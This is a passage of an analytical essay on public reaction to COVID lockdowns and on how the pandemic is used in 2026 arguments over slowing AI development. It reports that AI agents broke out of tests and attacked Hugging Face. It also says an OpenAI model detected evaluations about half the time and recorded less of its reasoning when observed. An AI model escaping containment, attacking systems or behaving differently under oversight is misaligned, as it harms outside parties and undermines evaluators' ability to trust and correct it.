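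It is not clear that lockdowns had much to do with this. The share of five-year-olds with both doses also fell in England, where most people still approve of the lockdowns. It dropped from 86.8% to 83.7% over the same years, after a slower decline in the five years before the pandemic. UNICEF reported in 2023 that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines had fallen in 52 of 55 countries, with some of the steepest drops in Japan and South Korea, neither of which ordered its whole population to stay at home. Missed appointments, false claims online and arguments over the COVID-19 vaccines themselves are all plausible causes.

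*Public Likely To Comply With Lockdown Measures To Halt New Pandemic* (PoliticsHome, 2025) reports a Savanta poll of 2,205 people in the UK about a full lockdown in a future pandemic. Compared with 2020, 38% said they would be more likely to comply, 36% would comply to the same extent and 22% would be less likely to. Most would support a lockdown lasting between four and 16 weeks, but support fell markedly beyond that. Only 25% of people intending to vote for Reform UK said they would be more compliant, compared with 50% of Labour's supporters.

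Savanta's research director thinks some of the 38% may be tacitly admitting they broke the rules last time. People also tend to give pollsters the responsible answer, so the figure may be too high whether or not he is right. The 22% deserve more attention than a group of that size normally would, because reluctant people tend to live near and mix with one another, and an epidemic can persist in such groups while the rest of the country stays at home.

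### Votes gained and lost

Governments that imposed lockdowns gained support at first. In *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support*, Bol, Giani and colleagues (2021) used a survey conducted in 15 Western European countries in March and April 2020. They compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown began with those who answered just after. People who answered after the lockdown began were more likely to say they would vote for the leader's party, trusted the government more, and were more satisfied with democracy.

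The lockdown may not have caused all of this, because infections were rising quickly at the same time. Schraff (2021) examined similar data from the Netherlands and attributed the gain in trust to rising infections, which made people rally behind whoever was in charge. With either explanation, voters did not punish leaders for locking down that spring.

The table shows what happened to four governing parties at the polls.

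| Governing party | Last vote before the pandemic | First vote after March 2020 | Second vote after March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, New Zealand | 37% (2017) | 50% (2020) | 27% (2023) |
| Labor, Western Australia | 42% (2017) | 60% (2021) | 41% (2025) |
| Labor, Victoria | 43% (2018) | 37% (2022) | Due in November 2026 |
| Conservatives, United Kingdom | 44% (2019) | 24% (2024) | None yet |

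Labor's gains in Western Australia's 2021 election are poor evidence that voters reward lockdowns. The state had closed its borders and spent very few days in lockdown before the election, so voters were grateful for a nearly normal life. By 2025 Labor had lost all the vote share it gained in 2021, but it stayed in office with about the same share as before the pandemic. That looks like gratitude wearing off, since a backlash should have pushed Labor's share below its pre-pandemic level.

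Victoria is a harder test, because Melbourne spent 262 days in lockdown, among the longest totals of any city. Labor's vote share fell by about six points in the 2022 state election, with large swings against it in some of the suburbs hit hardest by the restrictions, but it kept a big majority. Six points is a plausible upper limit for the lockdowns' effect, since a government that has been in office for eight years usually loses some votes anyway.

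Labour's large loss of support in New Zealand is the best evidence that voters punished a government for restrictions after they ended, but the timing fits that explanation badly. The government scrapped most of its remaining restrictions in September 2022. In January 2023, just after Chris Hipkins replaced Jacinda Ardern as prime minister, a 1News poll put Labour on 38%, slightly ahead of its main rival. Voters who had left Labour for good over lockdowns are unlikely to have come back in January. Labour lost another 11 points in the nine months before the election, when hardly any restrictions were left and well over half of voters named the cost of living as one of the country's most important problems. New Zealand First, which had courted opponents of vaccine mandates, returned to parliament with 6% of the vote, which is probably a fair indication of how many voters cared most about mandates.

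Inflation and other grievances hurt almost all incumbents in 2024. The *Financial Times* found that every governing party that faced an election in a developed country that year lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records. Japan's governing coalition lost its majority, although Japan had never penalised people for leaving their homes. Sweden's centre-left government, which never ordered a lockdown, had already lost office in 2022. Governments lost support whether or not they had locked down, so lockdowns can't be the main reason for their losses.

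American governors are a closer comparison, because they faced voters in the same month and the same economy. In November 2022 only one sitting governor lost. Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, whose orders drew armed protesters to the state capitol, won by more than ten points, and Ron DeSantis of Florida, the best-known opponent of restrictions, won by nineteen. These results suggest that voters nationwide did not strongly favor either supporters or opponents of restrictions.

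The far right did not gain support from the restrictions everywhere. The Alternative for Germany campaigned against them in 2021, and its vote share fell from 12.6% to 10.4%. Its share had doubled by 2025, after the restrictions had ended and political debate had shifted to migration and the economy. In Austria, a party founded to oppose the measures won 6% in a state election in 2021 and then almost vanished. However, the Freedom Party, which came first nationally in 2024 with 29%, had adopted much of the same cause.

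The effects of restrictions and inflation are not easy to separate. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2022 that government support during the pandemic had added about three percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. If restrictions made that support necessary, some of the anger about prices was indirectly about restrictions. But voluntary distancing would have closed many of the same businesses anyway, and voters angry about food prices rarely blamed stay-at-home orders.

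### What drives the anger

The people who suffered most from the restrictions are mostly not the angriest about them, which suggests that harm is not the main cause of the backlash. British parents of school-age children approve of the school closures almost as much as everyone else. In the United States, 80% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans say the pandemic took some toll on their lives, yet Republicans are four times as likely to say that there should have been fewer restrictions. Pew asked about restrictions in people's own area, and Republicans were more likely to live in states that lifted them early. The question about toll covers illness and bereavement as well as closures, so this is only a rough test of whether people's losses predict their views.

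There is better evidence that the length of restrictions matters. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 49,116 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. Fatigue, meaning the feeling of being unable to keep up with the restrictions, grew over time and with stricter rules. The researchers interviewed some people more than once, and found that those who became more fatigued later became more discontented. The discontent was broad, and included support for protests and belief in conspiracy theories.

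But their surveys ended while restrictions were still in force, so they don't show how long the discontent lasted. The British polls suggest that it faded for most people. Britain spent months under stay-at-home orders, yet more people there now think the rules were too weak than think they were too strong. Fatigue therefore seems to explain unrest in 2021 well, but opinion in 2026 less well.

When officials break the rules, trust should fall suddenly, and only in the government concerned. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) found this pattern in *The Cummings effect*. Confidence in the government dropped in England in late May 2020, after newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings had driven from London to Durham during the lockdown, while Scotland and Wales saw no comparable drop in confidence in their own governments. The Conservatives fell behind in the polls in December 2021, when reports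 emerged of parties in Downing Street. But people were often angry about the parties because they had kept to the rules and thought the rules mattered. Officials' hypocrisy therefore explains much of the contempt for Johnson's government but very little of the belief that lockdowns were wrong.

Vaccine mandates explain the intensity of the backlash better than its size. Protesters occupied the grounds of New Zealand's parliament and truckers blockaded Ottawa in early 2022, when mandates were a larger grievance than lockdowns. Schrupp considers the German debate about compulsory vaccination the most divisive of the pandemic, one that split families and friends, even though 57% of Germans supported a mandate. When a rule makes a few people lose their jobs, it harms them severely and gives them a strong reason to keep fighting. But mandates can't explain why American opinion had split by the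 summer of 2020, before there was a vaccine.

Jørgensen and colleagues' data give some support to the prevention paradox. Fatigue fell when deaths rose, so people were least patient when the danger was least visible. The German swing in January 2022 looks similar, but Omicron really was milder, so people who relaxed were responding sensibly to the news.

Over the longer term, the pattern contradicts the paradox, which implies that Americans in states with few deaths should be the most inclined to think the danger was exaggerated. Republican-led states had the higher death rates by January 2023, yet 80% of Republicans think the news media exaggerated the risks, against about 30% of Democrats. State averages can mislead, since a Republican may live in a Democratic state, and comparing individuals within the same county would be a much better test. Still, neighbours lived through the same epidemic,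 so what they saw of it is unlikely to explain a fifty-point gap between them.

The last factor, party, predicts American opinion better than anything else on this list. If people took their view from politicians and media they already trusted, Republicans and Democrats should have agreed until their leaders diverged and then split quickly, even where the rules were the same. At first, most Republicans and Democrats did support the limits on gatherings and businesses, and in the first weeks most Americans thought health officials were doing well, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). Lee told her Harvard audience that Republican and Democratic states also began with similar policies but were deeply polarised by early September 2020, the Harvard Gazette reports. Britain has a similar but weaker party divide. Half of Reform UK's voters think the government was too strict, while half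 of Conservative voters think it got the balance right.

Party affiliation can explain who objects, but it doesn't show that the objections are baseless. Republicans were already more likely to say that the country had given too little weight to individual choice, businesses and schoolchildren, and someone with those priorities could object without prompting. The parties could also have taken different sides. Parmet points out that Republican leaders criticised the Obama administration in 2014 for doing too little to restrict movement during the Ebola outbreak. The party's history therefore didn't require it to oppose restrictions in 2020.

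## How COVID is invoked for and against slowing AI

In the 2026 argument over slowing AI, some writers cite COVID-19 to show how much harm frightened governments can do, and others cite it to show what happens when people ignore an early warning. The comparison seems much more common in columns and viral essays than in politicians' statements. Donald Trump's main public objection to a slowdown is that the United States might lose to China.

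### The proposals so far

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of tests at more than one company and attacked outside computer systems. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that, in the worst case, OpenAI noticed nothing until it was told by Hugging Face, the platform its agents had hacked.

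An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up its phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though he does not want them to halt training. This was partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI behave as its makers intend. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, moves on to common limits for companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt to coordinate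 with governments such as China's.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips for training AI, wants AI companies to run "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Trump answered that "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to a BBC analysis carried by MyJoyOnline. On 19 September he posted that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

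The fear of losing to China may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States could probably slow down somewhat and keep its lead.

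The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) covers a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, calls the November midterm elections a Democratic landslide, but Trump has two more years in office and could veto such a law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, is voluntary.

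The companies have taken small steps themselves. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, according to Rodriguez in the December podcast *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. It may wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough by then, and smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying no security incident prompted the delay.

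Amodei announced that delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also proposed a law that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these waits would gain. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible.

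| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. These estimates are medians with wide ranges, and they generously assume that a company applies the wait to every small improvement in its models. Even if the true effect were twice as large, the proposed law would gain less than the year or two that Amodei wants. People who invoke lockdowns are therefore comparing them with an AI policy that nobody has yet tried.

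### COVID as a reason to distrust the alarm

Critics of a slowdown cite COVID-19 to argue that the alarm about AI is exaggerated, that it serves a political party, that emergency powers outlast emergencies, and that experts hide how uncertain they are. They often don't separate these claims, though a reader could easily accept one and reject the rest.

Trump has called the fear of mass extinction from AI a "hoax", according to the columnist Thomas Friedman. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also treats the danger as exaggerated. It describes the fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit's forecast, made the year before COVID-19 spread, that a new disease would quickly kill tens of millions of people. The article puts the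 actual toll at 7 million over three years.

This is a poor example, because the pundit was roughly right. The figure of 7 million includes only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths is about three times as high.

Victor Davis Hanson, a conservative historian, also lists COVID-19 as a panic, along with the "population bomb" and nuclear winter. But in his Townhall column, from about six weeks before the midterms, he accepts that the virus at first "warranted serious concern" and that more than a million Americans died. He mainly objects to the response, especially school closures when children were in little danger. The evidence supports much of what he says about long school closures but not the idea that the virus was a false alarm, so it gives no reason to think the danger from AI is imaginary. If anything, his complaint suggests that governments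 should choose their measures against AI risks carefully.

Hanson and Gary Bauer, a conservative activist, both think the alarm about AI serves the Democrats. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), Bauer asks whether AI panic is "this election year's COVID" and says that every Democratic governor used the virus as an excuse to lock down. But at least 19 of the 43 governors who issued stay-at-home orders were Republicans. Bauer also claims, without good evidence, that Democrats used the pandemic to make cheating easier in the 2020 election.

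The timing also fits poorly with the idea that people raised the alarm about AI only to win the midterms, since Amodei published his proposals for a law four weeks after the vote. Hanson himself credits two Republican senators, John Kennedy and Josh Hawley, with years of reasonable proposals for regulating AI. According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Some Democrats may still be exploiting the issue, but that would not show that the danger is imaginary.

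The suspicion of a political plot has reached a large audience even without the COVID comparison. Parker Thayer, a researcher at a conservative think tank, alleged a push to "regulate AI into oblivion" in a post with nearly eight million views. The BBC analysis on MyJoyOnline calls his view extreme and unproven.

### Emergency powers and experts

Roger Bate makes the most careful case against slowing AI in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, written for the Brownstone Institute, which grew out of opposition to lockdowns. The article appeared in January 2026, before the summer's incidents. Bate does not deny that AI could be dangerous, but he argues that once officials believe the stakes are existential, they gain more from looking decisive than from admitting doubt, and have more to lose by correcting a mistake. He contrasts private companies, which face lawsuits and may lose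 customers when they do harm, with governments trying to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe, which can call their failures necessary and keep their reasons secret. Only governments could enforce a halt to AI development, and he thinks their conduct during the pandemic gives little reason to trust them with that power.

Bate is probably right that a government could misuse such a power. Amodei's proposal, which Lifland quotes, would let an agency "increase substantially" the initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and Bate would presumably see that as an invitation to overreach. Amodei partly meets this objection by calling for a well-defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret judgements.

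Bate's claim that governments rarely give up emergency powers willingly is weaker. Most American states lifted their stay-at-home orders within about three months, and many legislatures later limited the powers behind them. Bate could fairly reply that some of this happened only because voters, courts or legislators pushed for it. But the remedy would then be to write time limits and exit conditions into the law, and he does not explain why those would fail for AI.

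He also relies on competition to discipline companies, while many people who fear AI think competition makes companies careless. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Liability is a better safeguard, though Hanson complains that OpenAI is resisting it. Neither competition nor liability would help much if the first serious accident caused more damage than any company could pay for.

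In *AI Is COVID 2.0*, J.B. Shurk (2026) appeals to the American Bill of Rights. He recalls that in 2020 even self-described libertarians told him that a health emergency was no time to question the authorities, and he argues that emergencies are exactly when rights matter. That principle is sound, and it doesn't depend on his beliefs that COVID-19 was a "harsh flu" and the response a "globalist operation". It is less clear which right a limit on AI training would threaten. Unlike a stay-at-home order, which applies to everyone, such a limit would apply to a few very large companies, though enforcing it might require governments to monitor who buys and uses chips.

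The headline of *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) also makes the comparison, but Michael Lind's case for relying mainly on existing law does not depend on the pandemic. He thinks governments should regulate AI by its uses, for example in medicine or national security, because it is a tool with many applications and not a single technology. He cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, as agreeing with Trump that existing law is adequate. Khan's post only partly supports him, since she also wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcement. Existing law also mostly punishes harm after it happens, which does little to reassure someone who fears a catastrophe.

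The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* mocks the idea that only "the expert class" can oversee AI when its record on COVID-19 is "less than stellar". This complaint is hard to dismiss, because Francis Collins has admitted that health officials attached no value to the disruption they caused. But distrust of experts does not clearly favour either side of the AI debate, because many of the people asking for a slowdown are also building the technology. Someone who distrusts Amodei's warnings has no obvious reason to trust his assurance that AI can be built safely. Friedman wants to slow AI down partly because he thinks the companies are hiding how little they understand their own models.

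### COVID as an ignored warning

People who want to slow AI more often compare the present with the weeks before the first lockdowns. The best-known example is "Something Big Is Happening", which the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published earlier in 2026. It went viral, and it opens with "Think back to February 2020". Antena 3, a Romanian news channel, discusses it in a version of a *New York Times* essay. The essay describes the start of the pandemic as a frequent comparison for panic about AI, probably because people remember how dizzying exponential growth felt.

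The analogy is useful for showing how a danger can look small until shortly before it is large. If infections double every three days, 100 infections become about 3,200 after 15 days and about 100,000 after 30. On day 15, people see almost nothing wrong, although they have only 15 days left to act. Shumer wants readers to consider whether they are at a similar point with AI now.

The *Times* essayist has two replies. The first is that infections soon stopped growing exponentially because people changed how they lived. By February 2020, China had imposed quarantines, the United States had restricted travel, and American scientists had designed the vaccine. According to the essay, only a third of Americans had caught the virus by the time mass vaccination began that December. The blood-donor data suggest an even smaller share. This is a good reply to anyone who treats disaster as inevitable,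 but it does not help opponents of a slowdown, because infections slowed only after people took the danger seriously.

The other, stronger reply is that a virus needs only contact between people to spread, while AI has to get past bureaucracies, physical limits and politics before it changes much. Forecasts have been accurate about tasks with clear rules, such as programming and mathematics, but far too bold about everything else. A decade after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would end radiology as a profession, the United States has more radiologists than ever. One prominent forecaster suggested that AI could bring economic growth of 30% this decade, but the American economy is growing by less than 2%. These failures are a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden economic upheaval, but they are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because computer networks also have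 clear rules.

Friedman uses February 2020 differently, recalling that Trump played down the virus that month. He thinks the pandemic and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were both failures of imagination. Experts had prepared for such events in theory, but few people in power pictured them happening. He would rather be the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than someone who "got eaten by it", and wants to slow AI until people are sure they can control it. His comparison has probably reached many policymakers, because he is one of the most widely read columnists in the United States and his column appeared in the week of the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

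Friedman and Hanson both choose their examples by outcome. Friedman lists disasters that people failed to imagine, and Hanson lists alarms that he thinks came to nothing. Neither list shows how often such warnings come true, which a reader would need to know to judge a new one. COVID-19 is on both lists, which suggests that its place in the argument depends more on the writer's view of AI than on what happened in 2020.

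Crying wolf also does more harm than Friedman allows. In the fable, the villagers ignore the real wolf because of the earlier false alarms. If a slowdown came to look pointless, people might likewise ignore a later and better-founded warning. This is a reason to choose alarms carefully, but not to keep quiet. Friedman does say that he will "stand down" when the United States and China begin working together to defend water systems, power grids and the internet.

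### Whether a shock would lead to a good response

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, use COVID-19 to argue against waiting for a serious accident, which many people assume would persuade governments to slow AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, since few people do it and it has brought little benefit. Governments imposed no such global ban, and the subject has since become so political that one may now be harder to achieve.

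They expect that an AI disaster could go the same way. The AI that causes it will probably be much weaker than the kind they fear most, so companies could blame the user or say the answer is a smarter model. They also cite the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the 2001 attacks and got afterward. In their view, a government in shock tends to adopt whatever plan is ready, so supporters of a ban should prepare one now.

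The response to the summer's incidents only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The companies spoke of the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, and some delayed training. Governments did much less. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House got companies to sign a voluntary accord. This is more than the shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but far from the ban they want. The incidents did little economic damage, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster that killed people.

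Bate, Yudkowsky and Soares all think institutions handled COVID-19 badly. Bate sees that failure as a reason not to give institutions power over AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason to settle the plan before a crisis. Either conclusion can follow from the same history, and the choice depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Bate's caution is sensible if a regulator's mistake could at worst waste years of progress, but if a company's mistake could kill everyone, even a clumsy regulator may be better than none.

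### Whether people would notice a pause

A third group thinks the comparison with lockdowns fails because a pause on AI research would barely affect daily life. They argue that lockdowns caused a backlash because they disrupted nearly everyone's life, and that most people would see a pause as a remote political question because it would close no schools and keep nobody at home. This argument appears mostly in online forums about AI risk, and far fewer people have probably seen it than have read Shumer or Friedman.

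Rodriguez makes a similar point for a wider audience. She says companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do today. An October working paper by more than two dozen researchers proposes a pause based on this distinction. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years.

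A pause on training is easy to confuse with the withdrawal of a model people already use. According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Losing a model they rely on is much more likely to make people resentful than never getting a new one.

The main objection is that people might feel a pause through the economy. ChinaTalk expects American AI companies and the stock market to "take a hit" from a slowdown. Friedman cites reports that Trump dismisses the danger because he fears a slower AI boom could cause a market crash and a recession. Bauer thinks the panic threatens record retirement savings and a surge in construction work, among other things. People who lost their savings or jobs because of a pause would not find it abstract, even if every chatbot kept working.

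The market's reaction to Anthropic's delay is only slightly reassuring. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once, and a six-week delay at one company is weak evidence of what a ten-year, industry-wide pause would do.

A long pause would also delay some of the benefits of AI, including new medicines. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei gives this as a reason not to give up on AI. Patients would rarely know which treatment they had missed, so they would be less likely to protest than parents whose children's school had closed. A pause could therefore do a lot of harm without causing much of a backlash, and a lack of public anger would not be evidence that the pause was justified.

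## Where the comparison with an AI slowdown holds and where it fails

An AI slowdown resembles a lockdown in that its benefits would be unseen, since nobody would see a catastrophe it had prevented. Its harms would be harder to see than a lockdown's, because most of what it took away would be things people never saw. The common claim that both policies have visible harms and unseen benefits is therefore only half right about the harms.

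### Who would see the losses

In a lockdown, a waiter knew he had lost his job and a parent knew that the school was shut. If companies stopped training new models, some people would see their losses just as clearly, including investors in AI companies, chip suppliers, and the engineers and construction workers who build models and data centres. Most other people would lose out because benefits such as new medicines arrived later, and they would rarely know it. Economists could only estimate that loss, and they could disagree about it as much as epidemiologists do about how many deaths lockdowns averted.

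Lockdowns were at a political disadvantage because people could see closed schools but not averted deaths. With an AI pause, the main benefit and most of the losses could only be estimated, so people's existing views of AI would probably decide which seemed larger. The visible losses would fall on fewer people, many of them rich and well organised, so opposition would be more likely to begin with lobbying than with street protests. Parmet saw a sign of this kind of influence in the pandemic, when many American states reopened bars before schools.

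Some people would even see an AI slowdown as a gain if it meant fewer data centres near them. In an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) from around the start of June, 60% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own community and 24% supported it.

The table compares a lockdown with two AI measures that are easy to confuse.

| | Lockdown | Stopping the training of new models | Withdrawing a model in use |
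|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Nearly everyone | Investors, developers, chip suppliers, builders | The model's users and its maker |
| When they notice | The same day | Within months for companies; perhaps never for patients | The same day |
| Places without the measure | Sweden, a few American states | None that would escape a global catastrophe | Users of other models |
| When benefits show | Within weeks | After years, if ever | Rarely |
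| What makes it safe to end | Vaccines or few infections | Better ways to align and test models | Better safeguards on that model |

Researchers could roughly estimate what the COVID-19 restrictions achieved by comparing places with different rules, such as Sweden and the American states. A catastrophe on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would allow no such comparison, because it would hit countries that had paused AI development as hard as those that had not. If one country kept training models and nothing went wrong, people everywhere would have some reason to think the danger was exaggerated, but if the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to learn from it. Smaller harms are easier to study, because companies take different precautions and researchers can compare how often their models misbehave.

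An AI slowdown would also take longer to show results. By May 2020, European governments could point to falling infections. A pause on training has no equivalent measure, so its supporters would have to show what researchers had learned during the pause.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest case so far of an AI restriction that ordinary users felt was the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but did not require a general shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off all users because the order took effect immediately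 and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned on 1 July. The suspension lasted about 19 days by these dates, though press accounts describe it as two or three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that it left the company and the government in a "fragile truce".

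Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The software developer Simon Willison reposted the company's statement and wrote, "Well this is nuts" (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Customers mostly complained about money. Many had upgraded their accounts to try the model, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report. Anthropic offered partial refunds, but only to people who had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June, and some Americans said they had received nothing. Europeans did better because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days.

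National opinion about AI barely moved. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans from 22 to 28 June, during the suspension, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier and 52% in the summer of 2023. The question was about AI in general, so it could easily miss resentment among the people who lost access.

The suspension is a weak test of how people would react to losing a model they rely on. Fable 5 seems to have been on sale for only about three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Most people also had little at stake. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 27% of Americans had used AI for school or work projects, and another 27% volunteered that they had never used it. Withdrawing every chatbot for a year would be a much stronger test, but we would still learn little from it about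 how people would react to a ban on training, which would leave those chatbots running.

### What the polls on slowing AI can predict

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Four polls from 2026 put the question in different ways:

- In February, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
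- In March, 66% agreed in an Ipsos poll that the development of AI needs to slow down, according to the campaign group Public Citizen (2026).
- In May, 71% told the Economist and YouGov that the pace was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- In early October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*.

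These answers don't tell us how people would judge a pause once it began. None of the questions reported here included a downside of slowing AI, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ten-year ban on training. Early support for the COVID-19 restrictions did not last among Republicans, even though it formed after people had begun to feel the hardship. People who support slowing AI have not yet felt any hardship from a slowdown, so their support is probably even less secure.

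Majority support for slowing AI is also not new. Public Citizen cites an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. Three years of majority support have not produced a federal law to slow AI, which suggests that the support is widespread but weak.

### Incidents, and a quiet year

Visible incidents should weaken the prevention paradox. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave people evidence of danger that does not depend on how a later pause turns out. But the October poll found about the same share saying "too fast" as Pew had found in February. The two questions offered different answer choices, so the comparison only weakly suggests that the incidents did little to change opinion.

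Amodei expects people to dismiss the attack because "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal". Research on near misses suggests he is right to worry. Incidents with unclear causes persuade even fewer people. Nautilus reported that failures in air traffic control, banking and other networks in November led to fears of AI-powered attacks. Until investigators establish what happened, the failures are weak evidence for either side.

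After a pause on training, existing models would stay in use, and criminals would keep finding new ways to exploit them. Attacks might therefore continue through the following year, and opponents could call the pause a failure even though it was never supposed to stop those attacks.

A quiet year would not show that the alarm was false if the feared catastrophe required a more capable model than any that existed, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had trained one. In that case, the catastrophe could not have happened that year, whether or not such a model would have been dangerous. As in the earlier probability example, low harm is almost no evidence about a threat when the measures were certain to stop it. Many people would probably still take the quiet year as proof of a false alarm.

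Amodei wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If companies slow down and this does not happen, we will not be able to tell from that alone whether the slowdown prevented it or his forecast was wrong.

### Designing a pause that could keep support

An exit condition is probably the most important safeguard, but it is the hardest to write for AI. Germany's federal law of April 2021 used the local infection rate as its condition, which anyone could check. A pause on training might end when new models pass safety tests. But Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The pause could end too early if a model behaves well only during tests. New Zealand had a different problem: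 its original goal of eliminating the virus became unreachable. A law on pausing AI should therefore state what happens if nobody can meet its condition.

An expiry date provides a backstop, and Pennsylvania's voters chose one for their governor's emergency declarations in 2021. The vote shows that people who had lived through restrictions wanted such limits, but not that setting one in advance would have prevented their anger. A fixed end date for an AI pause might also encourage companies to stockpile chips so that they could advance quickly once it ended. Requiring legislators to vote on renewal at that date would reduce this incentive, because companies could not be sure the pause would end.

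Governments should also publish estimates of the harm they expect a pause to do, and say how uncertain those estimates are. Foad and colleagues' respondents supported most restrictions even though they judged, on average, that the restrictions did more harm than good, so candour may lose governments less support than they fear. Macedo and Lee's complaint that officials ignored the harms would have been much harder to make against a government that had published an estimate of them in 2020. Few governments tried this, so there is little direct evidence that it preserves trust.

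School closures show the value of narrow targets, because the best studies found that the closures did pupils great harm and had a fairly small effect on infections in the wider community. But narrow rules can be harsh on the few people they affect, and vaccine mandates turned some of those people into the fiercest opponents of the whole response. Narrow rules can also affect people they don't cover. The Fable 5 order applied only to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no time to build a way to comply. Notice would have helped, though it also gives people time to evade a rule.

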